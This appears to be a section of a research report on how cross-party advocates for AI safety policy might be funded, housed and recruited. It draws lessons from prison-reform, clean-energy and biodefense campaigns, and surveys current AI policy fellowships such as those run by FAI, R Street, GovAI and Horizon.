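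Bores's defeat is the closest case to a penalty for supporting AI safety, but it is doubtful that it was one. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he had endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor, as well as at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

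Many voters may not have known where the candidates stood on AI. In the early primaries, both networks' advertisements were mostly about subjects such as immigration and health care, according to Particle's *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* (2026). At least one prominent Republican thought regulation was safe to support. Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed, and won the governorship of Florida.

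Maloy and Cowan won their nominations in June, almost three months before Trump called AI risk a hoax, so their victories can't show how Republican primary voters will treat a candidate who openly disagrees with him about it.

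## Who funds cross-party advocacy and how it affects trust

Donors don't always win agreement from the politicians they back. Byron Donalds, for example, supported state AI rules despite backing from donors who opposed them. Still, people often trust an argument less when they learn who paid for it. A cross-party campaign has to satisfy sceptics on both sides, and each side distrusts different donors.

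The campaigns on prisons, clean energy and biodefense raised money in very different ways. Liberal and centrist foundations paid conservatives who already wanted prison reform. Koch Industries, a conglomerate that prosecutors had once charged with environmental crimes, helped fund a prison-reform coalition with liberals. A Republican businessman paid for ClearPath, a clean energy group. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense took both philanthropic grants and gifts from companies that sell biodefense products.

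### Liberal money for conservative reformers

National Affairs reports that in the late 2000s the Public Welfare Foundation, an openly liberal grant-maker, funded Justice Fellowship and the Texas Public Policy Foundation. Pew also supported both groups. Seema Gajwani, who ran the Public Welfare Foundation's criminal-justice programme, did not mind that they talked about budgets and accountability instead of the foundation's own concerns. "They use different words, which is what we want them to do," she said.

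According to Dagan and Teles, the funders left the wording and the credit to conservatives. They also chose groups that were already working on prisons and mostly let those groups pick the issues. They neither advertised nor hid the grants.

The timing of the grants was probably the best protection against the accusation that liberal money had produced Marc Levin's opinions. Tim Dunn, a conservative, had paid for Levin's job in Texas before Pew or the Public Welfare Foundation gave anything. A new group that liberal donors had created to talk to conservatives would not have this protection.

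A foundation can influence advocacy without changing the wording, by picking conservatives whose goals match its own and no longer paying those who change their minds. Pew, which had a particular policy to promote, funded Levin's and Pat Nolan's advocacy and sent Jerry Madden to speak in the states where it was offering technical assistance. A legislator could hear a conservative recommend reform and an analyst explain how to do it without realising that Pew was supporting both.

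Dagan and Teles publicized these grants in National Affairs, which has many conservative readers, and Right on Crime kept its standing in the party. This suggests that conservative insiders could tolerate the money. It is weaker evidence about primary voters, who mostly don't read policy journals and might have reacted differently to an attack ad.

### Faison's fortune

Jay Faison could fund ClearPath without liberal money. He gave its foundation $165.6 million, which put him twelfth on The Chronicle of Philanthropy's list of the biggest American donors. His fortune did not come from energy, so he had no obvious financial reason to want subsidies for nuclear reactors.

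ClearPath has used this independence to defend itself. In April 2021, Richard Powell told a Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders that "we receive zero funding from industry" (Powell 2021). The assurance mattered because ClearPath asks Congress to help companies build reactors and carbon-capture plants, but it was ClearPath's own statement and covers only the period up to that date.

Faison (2016) wrote that many people found his work "a little strange" and "even a tad suspicious", and he responded with a long account of his life and his reasons for doing the work.

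ClearPath was less open about where its own grants went. It sent most of them through donor-advised funds at the Foundation for the Carolinas and Schwab Charitable. A donor to such a fund gives money to the charity that runs it and later recommends recipients, but the charity doesn't have to disclose which recipients got that donor's money. Powell told the Chronicle that all the grants supported ClearPath's mission but did not name the recipients. One known recipient was the Niskanen Center, whose climate director praised ClearPath in the same article. Readers who know about a grant can take it into account when weighing a recipient's praise, which they can't do when the recipient is undisclosed.

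ClearPath also has some outside support. The Mott Foundation's *General Purposes* lists a $500,000 grant for 2026 and mentions earlier ones. This support is small compared with Faison's gift, but it makes the group slightly less dependent on him.

### Koch Industries and white-collar crime

In February 2015 Koch Industries joined the ACLU, the liberal Center for American Progress and others in the Coalition for Public Safety. The Marshall Project's *Where Right Meets Left* (2015) describes the alliance as real and valuable, partly because support from the right gave liberals political cover. Steinzor (2016), in *Dangerous Bedfellows*, puts the coalition's budget at $2 million a year, from Koch Industries and the Arnold, Ford and MacArthur foundations. Lavender, in *What's Up with the Koch Brothers and Criminal Justice Reform?*, calls it a $5 million campaign. Both figures could be right if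 the larger one covers several years.

Charles and David Koch, who controlled the company, were unusual partners for liberals. A month earlier, their network of donors had announced a budget of $889 million to influence the 2016 elections. Neera Tanden, president of the Center for American Progress, said her group would keep criticising the Kochs but would work with them where they agreed.

The alliance came under strain that autumn over *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind. Some federal laws do not specify what a defendant must have known or intended, and Republicans wanted a default rule that would often require prosecutors to prove the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. Steinzor reports that, after months of negotiation, Senator Orrin Hatch demanded such a rule on the eve of a committee vote on sentencing reform. Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Democratic negotiators, called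 it a "Trojan horse". The senators refused, but the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee threatened to block sentencing reform unless it included the rule.

Critics linked Koch Industries' interest in criminal justice reform to a case from 2000, when federal prosecutors charged the company and four employees with breaking limits on benzene, a carcinogen, at a Texas refinery. The company's general counsel, Mark Holden, acknowledged that the case had partly inspired this interest. The American Prospect reports that the company pleaded guilty and paid $20 million, but in American University's *A Discussion on Criminal Justice Reform with Mark Holden* (2018), Holden says that the case was dismissed for lack of evidence. The two accounts may describe different parts of one settlement, since prosecutors often drop some charges in return for a guilty plea.

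The Intercept's *Koch "Alliance" on Criminal Justice Reform Exposed as Trojan Horse* (2015) argued that Koch's real aim was to protect itself, noting that only one of its 38 federal lobbyists had registered to work on criminal justice. An earlier Intercept article (2015) said Koch money was also helping to pay for Pennsylvania advertisements calling for tougher sentences. Tanden now said that the House bill on criminal intent "should not be part of any genuine discussion" of reform. The Center for Media and Democracy's *Adequacy of Criminal Intent Standards in Federal Prosecutions* (2016) said that almost all the groups pressing for the change received Koch funding, so an apparently broad movement may have depended heavily on one source.

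The company's later conduct counts against the idea that prison reform was only a disguise. Its representatives reportedly agreed in a private meeting to drop the provision if it endangered the rest of the reform. Three years later the Koch network lobbied for the First Step Act, which did not include the provision. The view of Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, fits this evidence better. He accepted that the Kochs sincerely opposed mass incarceration, but said, "They just also believe in helping corporate criminals get off the hook."

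Disclosure alone did not prevent the suspicion, since nobody had hidden Koch's role in the coalition. The company's willingness to support a bill without the part that benefited it probably helped more. Liberal groups were also freer to disagree because the ACLU had its own $50 million grant from George Soros's foundation to reduce incarceration. The alliance survived the dispute. *Removing Barriers to Opportunity & Expanding Freedom for All* (Level, 2019), a presentation by a Koch lawyer, lists the ACLU, the NAACP and the Brennan Center among the company's partners.

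### Mixed money in biodefense

The biodefense commission's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that works closely with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* records two grants totalling $2.97 million in 2020, following earlier support in 2018. Open Philanthropy gave another $1.35 million in December 2021, $5.2 million over two years in July 2022, and $4.6 million over two years in grants it labels 2025. The awards from 2020 onward total about $14.1 million.

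The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has also taken money from companies that sell biodefense products. A donor list it published, dating from when the conservative Hudson Institute was its fiscal sponsor, shows Bavarian Nordic, which makes a smallpox vaccine, as a donor at the time. Past donors include Emergent and Elusys, which have sold products against anthrax, and SIGA, which makes a smallpox drug. BIO, the trade association that commissioner Jim Greenwood led, also gave money.

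This creates a conflict of interest even if nobody did anything wrong. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) quotes a definition that requires only a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement. The commission called for more reliable funding of drugs and vaccines, which would benefit several of its donors. It might have given the same advice without their money, but a legislator deciding how much to spend should also ask someone the manufacturers don't fund.

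Open Philanthropy's grants may make the commission less dependent on industry, but the commission's list of funders gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies contributed. Publishing the amounts would help show how much the commission depends on industry.

### Experiments on disclosed funders

The most detailed measurement of how conflicts of interest affect trust comes from economics. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed economists and about 1,500 other Americans. Participants read the main finding of each of nine papers and rated how much they believed it, from "not at all" to "completely". The researchers then revealed a randomly chosen fact about the author, the funding or the data, and asked how it changed that belief. Conflicts reduced trust by 28 per cent on average.

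| What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The company supplying the data could review the paper | −52% |
| The company supplying the data had waived its right to review | +12% |
| The author's political views matched the findings | −17% on average |

A fee a hundred times larger lowered trust by only seven more percentage points, so a campaign would gain little trust by accepting smaller gifts from a suspect donor. The company's control over the results mattered much more than the fee, as trust fell by about half when the company could review them and rose when it had given up that right. This supports Pew's decision to leave the message to its grantees, although participants were judging data for research papers, not grants to advocates.

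The reductions may be larger than they would be in ordinary life, because the researchers told participants that the survey was about conflicts of interest and then drew attention to one in each example. A legislator's aide skimming a report may never look at the list of funders.

A trial among 393 Dutch psychiatrists tested a less obvious disclosure, a note about industry funding in a study summary. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation* reports that psychiatrists rated the summary's credibility at 4.64 on average with the note and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They gave lower ratings to summaries that reported a positive result, so they were not simply accepting whatever they read.

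Industry partners can also damage trust in a group that includes more neutral members. In the first of three experiments, Besley and colleagues told 526 Americans about a planned study of trans fats in food. They randomly varied whether the partners included the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a federal health agency and an advocacy group, using all 15 possible combinations. Across the experiments, people thought partnerships that included a company were less fair and were less willing to accept the research as legitimate. The biodefense commission could face the same problem, though here too the participants were judging research, not political advice.

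Government officials are closer to the people policy advocates want to persuade. Science 2.0's *Are Think Tanks More Credible To Government Employees?* describes an experiment by Doberstein in which officials read the same reports under different labels. They found a report more credible when it appeared to come from an academic than from a think tank. Officials may therefore trust think tanks less partly because they advocate for policies, regardless of who funds them.

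Opponents have good reason to attack a coalition's donors. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* reports experiments in which alleging that a scientist had a conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to the scientist's claim, but alleging sloppy work or a poor education did not.

Some of this distrust is justified. Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results in the sponsor's favour. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, which leave researchers less room to choose their methods. An AI policy group with unpopular donors could similarly reduce the problem by publishing its data and letting critics check its work.

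None of these experiments tested how congressional aides respond to a philanthropist with strong views about AI. They are a better guide to which facts make people suspicious than to how much trust an AI policy group would lose.

### Effective-altruist money in AI policy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traces much of Horizon's money to people associated with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy provided $2.9 million to start Horizon, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon's co-founder and its senior programme director had both worked at a Georgetown University think tank. The think tank's founder, Jason Matheny, has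 close ties to the movement and once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

The Examiner's main example of influence is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While his office hosted a Horizon fellow, it wrote letters with Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren about Nvidia's chip sales to China. In August 2025 Banks introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports, but so do national-security conservatives, and Banks could easily have reached that position without a fellow. His office did not tell the Examiner whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

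Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected more broadly that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write the rules for AI, which he called a conflict of interest. The charge does not quite fit the donors the Examiner names, because they are foundations, not AI companies, and export limits cost chipmakers sales. But the foundations and the industry are not fully separate, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A donor can also have a strong interest in a policy without making money from it.

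Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the offices hosting its fellows to direct their work. It said its donors and fellows both span the political spectrum. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. An anonymous source close to Horizon said that some fellows doubted effective altruism or export controls. Fellows have also published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation, which are better evidence because anyone can read them.

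The fellows' views vary, so it seems unlikely that the donors are running a disciplined campaign through them, though they could still have a milder influence. A donor who funds many people to study AI can lead Congress to give the subject more attention, even if the fellows disagree about what to do. Gajwani's foundation also relied on choosing people rather than telling them what to say.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name reflected its growing work for several donors, after years of working mainly with Moskovitz and Tuna. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political funders, still lists it as "left-of-center" under the new name, which is evidence of its reputation but not an independent finding about its politics.

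Since then, the association with effective altruism has become more damaging, because Trump's allies have made the movement what Nicastro called an "internal boogeyman". A group can't return a grant it spent three years earlier, so by accepting one it risks its donor becoming more controversial later. The biodefense commission shares this risk, although it first took Open Philanthropy's money to work on biological threats, well before Republicans began fighting among themselves over AI.

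### Money from AI companies and investors

The funding of the AI super PACs raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, part of the Public First network. Early backers of Public First's rival, Leading the Future, included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Investors in AI companies have a clear reason to prefer light regulation. Anthropic's interest is less obvious, because the safeguards would apply to its own products. Critics can argue that it wants rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Its defenders can answer that it has called for slower development across the industry, including at Anthropic.

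Neither argument helps a Republican expert whom opponents accuse of working for Anthropic. The administration removed Collin Burns from the federal AI testing office over his ties to the company, regardless of his views on regulation. An expert who wants to advise Republicans therefore has reason to avoid Anthropic's money, even if it comes without conditions. Money from Leading the Future's backers would create a similar problem with people who want stricter rules.

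### When quiet money becomes a liability

Quiet funding can look like secret funding until a journalist asks about a grant. Pew let conservatives take the credit for prison reform, but a curious legislator could have found out that Pew was paying. Funding work quietly in this way is tactful because it keeps attention on the argument. It becomes a liability if the group has claimed to be independent of the donor, or if the donor gains from the advice or controls what the group says.

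New America, which published Dagan and Teles's study of conservative prison reform, faced a scandal over donor influence in August 2017. The LSE Impact Blog (2017) recounts a New York Times report that New America was expelling the scholar Barry Lynn and his team for displeasing Google, a major donor. Lynn had welcomed a $2.7 billion fine against the company. The suggestion that Google's displeasure had led to the expulsion caused the damage, not Google's funding itself.

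The Quincy Institute's *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector* proposes that think tanks tell readers when a funder could benefit from a recommendation, even indirectly and even if the funder did not pay for that work. Under this rule, a biodefense commission that recommends buying vaccines would name the vaccine makers among its donors next to the recommendation. A group funded by an AI investor would likewise name that investor in a paper on AI regulation.

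The experiments suggest that disclosure can make an argument less persuasive, because readers who notice a conflict of interest will often discount it. But the public expects disclosure. In a 2019 survey of 1,253 Americans, reported in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 63 per cent said that whether scientists disclose their funders matters in deciding whether to believe a finding. None of the experiments described here tested whether people react more harshly when an opponent exposes a donor than when the group names the donor itself.

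When AI experts are placed in Congress, the politicians who will have to answer for hosting them most need to know who pays for the placements. A Republican senator can defend a fellow whose funding the office knew about and accepted. If the senator first hears of the donor from a reporter, the office may end the placement to protect itself, even if the fellow has done good work.

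## Working inside an ideological institution or founding a bipartisan one

A Republican office deciding whether to host an expert will also look at where the expert works. The earlier campaigns used three kinds of employer. Right on Crime is a programme inside a conservative think tank. ClearPath is a separate organisation that Jay Faison set up on the Republican side. The Council on Criminal Justice, Marc Levin's current employer, is a standalone organisation that recruits from both parties. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also has members from both parties, but it has relied on larger institutions to receive its funding.

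### What a host offers and what it can forbid

When the Texas Public Policy Foundation hired Levin in 2005, it had already promoted free-market policy for 16 years, so legislators who had never heard of him knew his employer's politics. The foundation also gave him an office, a salary and colleagues at similar think tanks in other states. It later found two well-known partners for Right on Crime, Prison Fellowship and the American Conservative Union Foundation, according to the Texas Tribune Festival's biography of Levin.

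A new organisation has to acquire all this for itself. The *Conspectus*, the founding plan of the Niskanen Center, which former staff of the libertarian Cato Institute launched in 2015, cited research by political scientists to argue that an organisation's influence depends largely on its age, size and range of subjects. Enough money could buy size and range quickly, but age was harder to make up for. The plan also noted that ideologues rarely trust research from a hostile source unless a friendly one validates it.

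An institution that lends its staff its reputation can also decide what they may argue. Jerry Taylor, Niskanen's founder, spent 23 years at Cato. In *The Alternative to Ideology*, Taylor (2018) describes how Cato ruled out one climate policy after another. In 2007 his colleague David Schoenbrod suggested a carbon tax in a Wall Street Journal article that identified him with Cato. Cato's managers were furious, and Schoenbrod resigned. Some libertarians wanted people harmed by climate change to sue polluters instead, but in 2010 Cato filed a legal brief against letting courts decide such cases. Taylor thought libertarians could support either remedy without giving up their principles, but he wrote that anyone who crossed the party line on questions like these risked unemployment.

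Taylor told Skibell (2017), in *Ex-skeptic on the libertarian case for climate action*, that he left Cato because it had no room for arguments in favour of a carbon tax. He may have had other reasons, since Miller (2019), in *A place for the GOP to mull life after Trump*, reports that Taylor and several colleagues left after a long internal war. But Schoenbrod's resignation suggests that Cato did limit dissent.

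A host institution can also undermine its staff's work without restricting what they say. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank in Chicago, put up a billboard with a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down within a day, but it had already embarrassed Eli Lehrer, who ran Heartland's insurance work from Washington. His office had received no warning, according to the Washington Examiner's *R Street Institute promotes quirky ‘conservative conservationism’*.

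Many insurers considered climate change a risk. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that State Farm and several others withdrew their support from Heartland. Lehrer left with all but one of the insurance team, and their new organisation, the R Street Institute, opened on 1 June. According to the Examiner's sympathetic account, they parted amicably and Heartland urged the team's donors to follow them. Lehrer objected to the billboard on principle, but it had also driven away his funders, so we can't tell whether he would have left over the principle alone.

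### R Street and Niskanen after the break

R Street started with five employees and $700,000 in annual revenue. By July 2025 it had about 80 staff and around $15 million in revenue, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Eli Lehrer* (2025). It kept its free-market outlook as it expanded from insurance into voting, climate, criminal justice and cybersecurity. It regularly works with environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth, so an ideological organisation can still have partners on the other side.

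Lehrer has criticised Trump on particular issues. He called the president's attacks on Harvard "an enormous violation of democratic norms" and objected to unsupported claims that offshore wind turbines harm whales. But he argued that the left was panicking over ordinary Republican policies, such as shrinking the federal workforce. This position has drawn criticism from the left. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Recent Profile of Eli Lehrer Fails to Provide Appropriate Context* (2025), a reader accused him of breezily dismissing concerns about authoritarianism.

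John Graham, a former George W. Bush administration official who sits on R Street's board, said he didn't think the Trump administration had affected R Street's agenda at all, though a board member would be expected to say that. Leaving a host also doesn't free an organisation from its donors. About half of R Street's money comes from corporations, which could leave R Street as the insurers left Heartland.

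Niskanen had a harder time after 2016. Miller reports that it had expected Hillary Clinton to become president and had planned to work with moderate Republicans in Congress during her presidency. Carlos Curbelo's 2018 carbon-tax bill came out of that plan. Curbelo said that Niskanen was "a partner throughout the whole process" and ran models for him as he wrote the bill. By the end of that year, he and dozens of other moderate Republicans had lost or given up their seats.

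Taylor had meanwhile moved away from his old allies. In October 2018 he announced that he had abandoned libertarianism, and ideology in general, in favour of moderation. That December Niskanen held a conference called "Starting Over: The Center-Right After Trump". The following spring Taylor told Miller that he wanted Larry Hogan, the Republican governor of Maryland, to run against Trump. The Washington Examiner reported that Niskanen had become a headquarters for "Never Trump" Republicans, and Taylor embraced the description.

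A later plan, the Niskanen Center's *Conspectus* (2019), still claimed "long-standing personal ties and credibility on the right". There was some evidence for this, since Republicans on the House Science Committee invited Joseph Majkut, a Niskanen climate expert, to testify in February 2019. But Oren Cass of the conservative Manhattan Institute asked how Niskanen's vision differed from the Obama administration's. The New Republic's *The Niskanen Center is a splendid policy shop* admired its ideas but found no group of Republican voters who wanted them. Niskanen's staff had earned their standing on the right at places like Cato, and it was bound to fade as conservatives stopped thinking of them as colleagues.

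Niskanen has outlasted both its original plan and its founder's presidency. *Niskanen Center announces leadership transition* (Tavlas, 2026) reports that Ted Gayer, president from 2022, stepped down in early 2026 and that the board's chairman, R.J. Lyman, became acting president that March. In the Niskanen Center's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the new president describes the center's purpose as combining a vigorous market economy with attention to everyone's welfare, a purpose many Democrats could share.

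R Street and Niskanen differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. R Street started with corporate donors and a subject that few voters cared about, while Niskanen's first causes included immigration and climate change. Still, Lehrer objected to particular decisions by Trump, whereas Taylor tried to replace him. Someone who thought Trump was dangerous might reasonably have made Taylor's choice, but that choice made Niskanen less able to persuade Republicans who supported Trump.

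### How Levin moved to a bipartisan council

Levin kept ties to his old employer when he changed jobs. On 14 January 2021, the Council on Criminal Justice (2021) announced that he would become its chief policy counsel on 18 January and remain a consultant to Right on Crime. The Council's *Meet The Team* also lists him as a senior adviser to Right on Crime. The announcement gives no reason for his move and mentions no dispute in Texas.

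The council's president was Adam Gelb, who had directed Pew's work on prisons while Pew was helping to fund Levin's advocacy. The two men had therefore worked toward the same reforms for years, Gelb as a funder of both sides and Levin as a conservative. In the announcement, Gelb praised Levin as a leader of the centre-right movement. The council also promoted Khalil Cumberbatch, a formerly incarcerated advocate, and gave him the job of finding members and partners with a wide range of experience.

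Levin spent almost 16 years at a conservative institution before joining the council. If he had started his career at a bipartisan body instead, he might have learned as much about prisons, but Republican legislators would have had less reason to regard him as one of their own. His case suggests that experts should earn a party's trust first and join a bipartisan body later. However, this is only one career, and Levin was unusually well known by the time he moved.

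### The biodefense commission's three hosts

The biodefense commission kept the same purpose when it changed hosts. For years its fiscal sponsor was the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. The commission thanked Hudson for this in its 2021 report, which it later filed with a House subcommittee (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2023), and again in its May 2024 report.

The record then becomes confusing because two undated versions of the commission's donation page differ. One says that Hudson will issue tax receipts. The other, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Support Us*, names New Venture Fund as the fiscal sponsor and the payee for cheques. On 25 September 2025, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) announced that it was joining the Atlantic Council, a think tank on international affairs.

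Most likely, Hudson sponsored the commission until at least May 2024, New Venture Fund took over sometime after that, and the commission moved to the Atlantic Council in 2025. The commission's donor list still names Hudson, but that page is probably out of date. The commission's old website now directs visitors to the Atlantic Council for current information.

The commission's announcement gives reasons for its last move, to the Atlantic Council, but does not explain why it left Hudson or New Venture Fund. Donna Shalala, the commission's Democratic co-chair, cited the Council's "global platform and network" and said that the commission wanted to do more work abroad. There is no evidence of a political quarrel. Hudson was still the sponsor in 2021 when the commission called the Trump administration's pandemic response disorganised, so a conservative host did not prevent it from criticising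 a Republican president.

The new arrangement is closer than a fiscal sponsorship. The commission is now an initiative within the council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, and its director and staff have moved there. This gives it contacts in other countries and a place to hold events. Its reports no longer carry a conservative institution's name. That name might have reassured some Republicans, though Tom Ridge and the other Republican commissioners were always more visible than Hudson.

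Open Philanthropy remained the commission's main donor throughout. Its support had passed $13 million by July 2022, HSToday reported, and later grants bring the total to more than $17.6 million. The commission could probably replace a host more easily than it could replace this donor.

### Choosing between the three

The table compares the three forms on five tests. The entries are judgements from a handful of cases, most of them successful organisations.

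| Test | Programme inside a conservative institution | New organisation on one side | Standalone bipartisan body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust within the party | High from the start, because of the host's name | Depends on the founders' reputations | Depends on individual members |
| Access to the other party | Good on a shared issue | Good on a shared issue | Built in |
| Control of the agenda | The host can overrule its staff | The founders decide, if donors will pay | Members from both parties have to agree |
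| Training junior people | Strong, and gives them party credentials | Strong if the organisation grows | Possible, but gives them weaker party credentials |
| When party leaders change course | Staff may have to follow or keep quiet | Staff can dissent, but may lose influence | Work can continue, but one party may stop listening |

The main argument for working inside an existing institution is that it saves time. In his first year, Levin could testify as a representative of a known conservative think tank. The risk is that the institution later changes its position. Niskanen's founding plan cites the Heritage Foundation, whose staff helped shape President George W. Bush's education law and the Massachusetts health reforms. Heritage's later leaders repudiated both. An expert who had spent years on either policy could have ended up working for an employer that opposed it.

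Founding a new organisation on the same side avoids that problem. Lehrer said that R Street had "a lot more freedom to say and do what we think is right" than a company or trade association. But he started with a team and sympathetic donors, and few experts who fall out with an employer can count on either. And if the party's positions shift and the new group's don't, the group can end up like Niskanen, with good ideas and few Republicans willing to adopt them.

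A bipartisan body is better placed to survive a change of government. The biodefense commission has kept working under presidents of both parties, and it claims some credit for Trump's and Biden's biodefense strategies and for Trump's 2025 AI plan.

Such a body is weak because few people feel strongly enough about it to defend it. Taylor admitted that moderates have little "connective tissue", while a shared cause easily unites ideologues. After its 2015 report, the biodefense panel planned to hire a government relations firm to increase its presence in Congress, according to Open Philanthropy. Such a firm can arrange meetings but can't supply voters who will reward legislators for acting on the panel's advice.

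But bipartisan bodies don't have to consist of moderates. A response to Taylor on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued that nobody can avoid ideology and that trying to can lead to worse errors. If that is right, a body that employs a committed conservative and a committed liberal may notice more of its own assumptions than one whose members all consider themselves pragmatic. On this view, it makes more sense that the Council on Criminal Justice hired Levin as a conservative.

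### Running both at once

Prison reformers used both kinds of institution. Analysts from Pew and the Council of State Governments worked with officials of both parties, while Right on Crime and the ACLU made separate arguments to their own supporters. Advocates on each side could use the same figures on probation failures or prison costs without agreeing on why they mattered.

The same division could work for other subjects. A bipartisan body would gather the evidence, publish its data and answer technical questions from any office. Separate groups on the right and left would employ their own staff and decide what to recommend. A young conservative could start at an institution like R Street, which now also works on AI, and later move to the bipartisan body, as Levin moved to the council. Most staff would work for only one organisation at a time, so a Republican office would not have to answer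 for what the progressive group published.

This costs more than a single organisation, because the groups need separate managers and fundraisers and will duplicate some work. If one donor pays for all of them, critics could also call the arrangement a front, as they did when they found Koch money behind most of the groups that wanted to change the law on criminal intent. That accusation would be harder to sustain if a conservative donor paid for the conservative group, as Tim Dunn did in Texas.

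The groups on each side also have to be free to reject the shared body's conclusions. If conservatives always endorsed its reports, other Republicans would soon stop treating their support as independent. Outsiders also need to check the evidence, because evaluators who help guide a programme, as the Urban Institute did in justice reinvestment, have a reason to judge it favourably.

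## How AI policy groups recruit across parties

AI policy already has both kinds of institution. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and R Street, two right-leaning think tanks, teach AI policy to conservatives and congressional staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service and GovAI, a think tank that studies how to govern AI, recruit people of any party. In summer 2026 FAI was teaching its third group of fellows and R Street its second, so most of their graduates haven't had time to build a career.

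### Courses and placements

The cheapest programmes teach people while they keep their jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* gave 20 people an eight-week introduction in summer 2026. They met weekly over lunch or dinner, went on a weekend retreat, and each wrote a two-page memo with a mentor's help. The course has since become the foundation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, with much the same syllabus, which covers defence, energy, competition with China, jobs, the basics of AI, and its effects on children and families.

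The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* takes only House and Senate policy staff. R Street planned its 2026 course as six Thursday evenings of drinks followed by off-the-record discussion with its own experts. R Street openly describes its viewpoint as a "market-oriented lens".

GovAI runs a longer course for government staff and think-tank researchers of either party. To list it on a CV, participants must attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a memo or opinion article, and pass an interview-based exam. FAI and R Street advertise no such exam. GovAI also pays people to do research in Washington for three months. Fellows explore the field for two weeks, then choose a topic and work on it with a supervisor, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

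Horizon goes further and places people in full-time jobs. Its next fellowship will have three stages, according to its own description in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). From January to March 2027, fellows will train part-time and mostly online in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. In April and May, they will apply to host offices, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. They will then work full-time for a host, at Horizon's expense. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience, can go only to think tanks.

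In July 2026 Horizon advertised a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for executive-branch offices short of staff with AI expertise. According to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), the fellowship sought people who could contribute from their first day, preferably with a security clearance.

| Programme | Open to | Length | Pay | Job placement |
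|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAI's fellowship | Conservative policy professionals | 8 weeks, 2–3 hours a week, plus a weekend | $1,500 | No |
| R Street's course | House and Senate policy staff | 6 evenings | None advertised | No |
| GovAI's course | Government and think-tank staff | 12 weeks, 5 hours a week | None, but free to attend | No |
| GovAI's DC fellowship | Anyone with the right to work in the US | 3 months, usually full-time | $21,000 | No, but fellows work at GovAI |
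| Horizon Fellowship | Technology experts, with or without policy experience | 6 or 12 months, renewable once | Base salary of $78,000 to over $190,000 | Think tanks, Congress or agencies |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | US citizens with relevant experience | Full-time | Salary of $170,000 to over $250,000 | Executive branch |

Government employees may have to decline some of these benefits. FAI tells fellows to ask their ethics offices before accepting the stipend, and GovAI tries to keep the dinners at its evening classes to $20 per person.

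Horizon and FAI also recruit together. Harvard's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026) advertises a free three-day workshop that the two groups scheduled in Washington for August 2026. The workshop was for people considering a career in AI policy, such as engineers, doctoral students and military personnel. Many past participants have gone on to the hosts' other programmes, including FAI's course for conservatives.

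In 2026, FAI, Horizon and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, also started the AI Policy Leadership Network for more established people. It began with almost 40 members, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). The members travelled to San Francisco to meet AI developers and were due to continue with private dinners in Washington.

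### What happened to the fellows

Horizon says over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. But people who apply for such fellowships already want these jobs, and some would have found them anyway.

Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting your foot in the door*, tried to separate the effect of a fellowship from the ambitions of its applicants. They compared fellows in four American public-service programmes with finalists who did not take part, using career data on 2,141 people. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job in the year after the fellowship, and a smaller difference lasted for at least eight years. However, 57 per cent of the finalists who did not take part also worked in government at some point.

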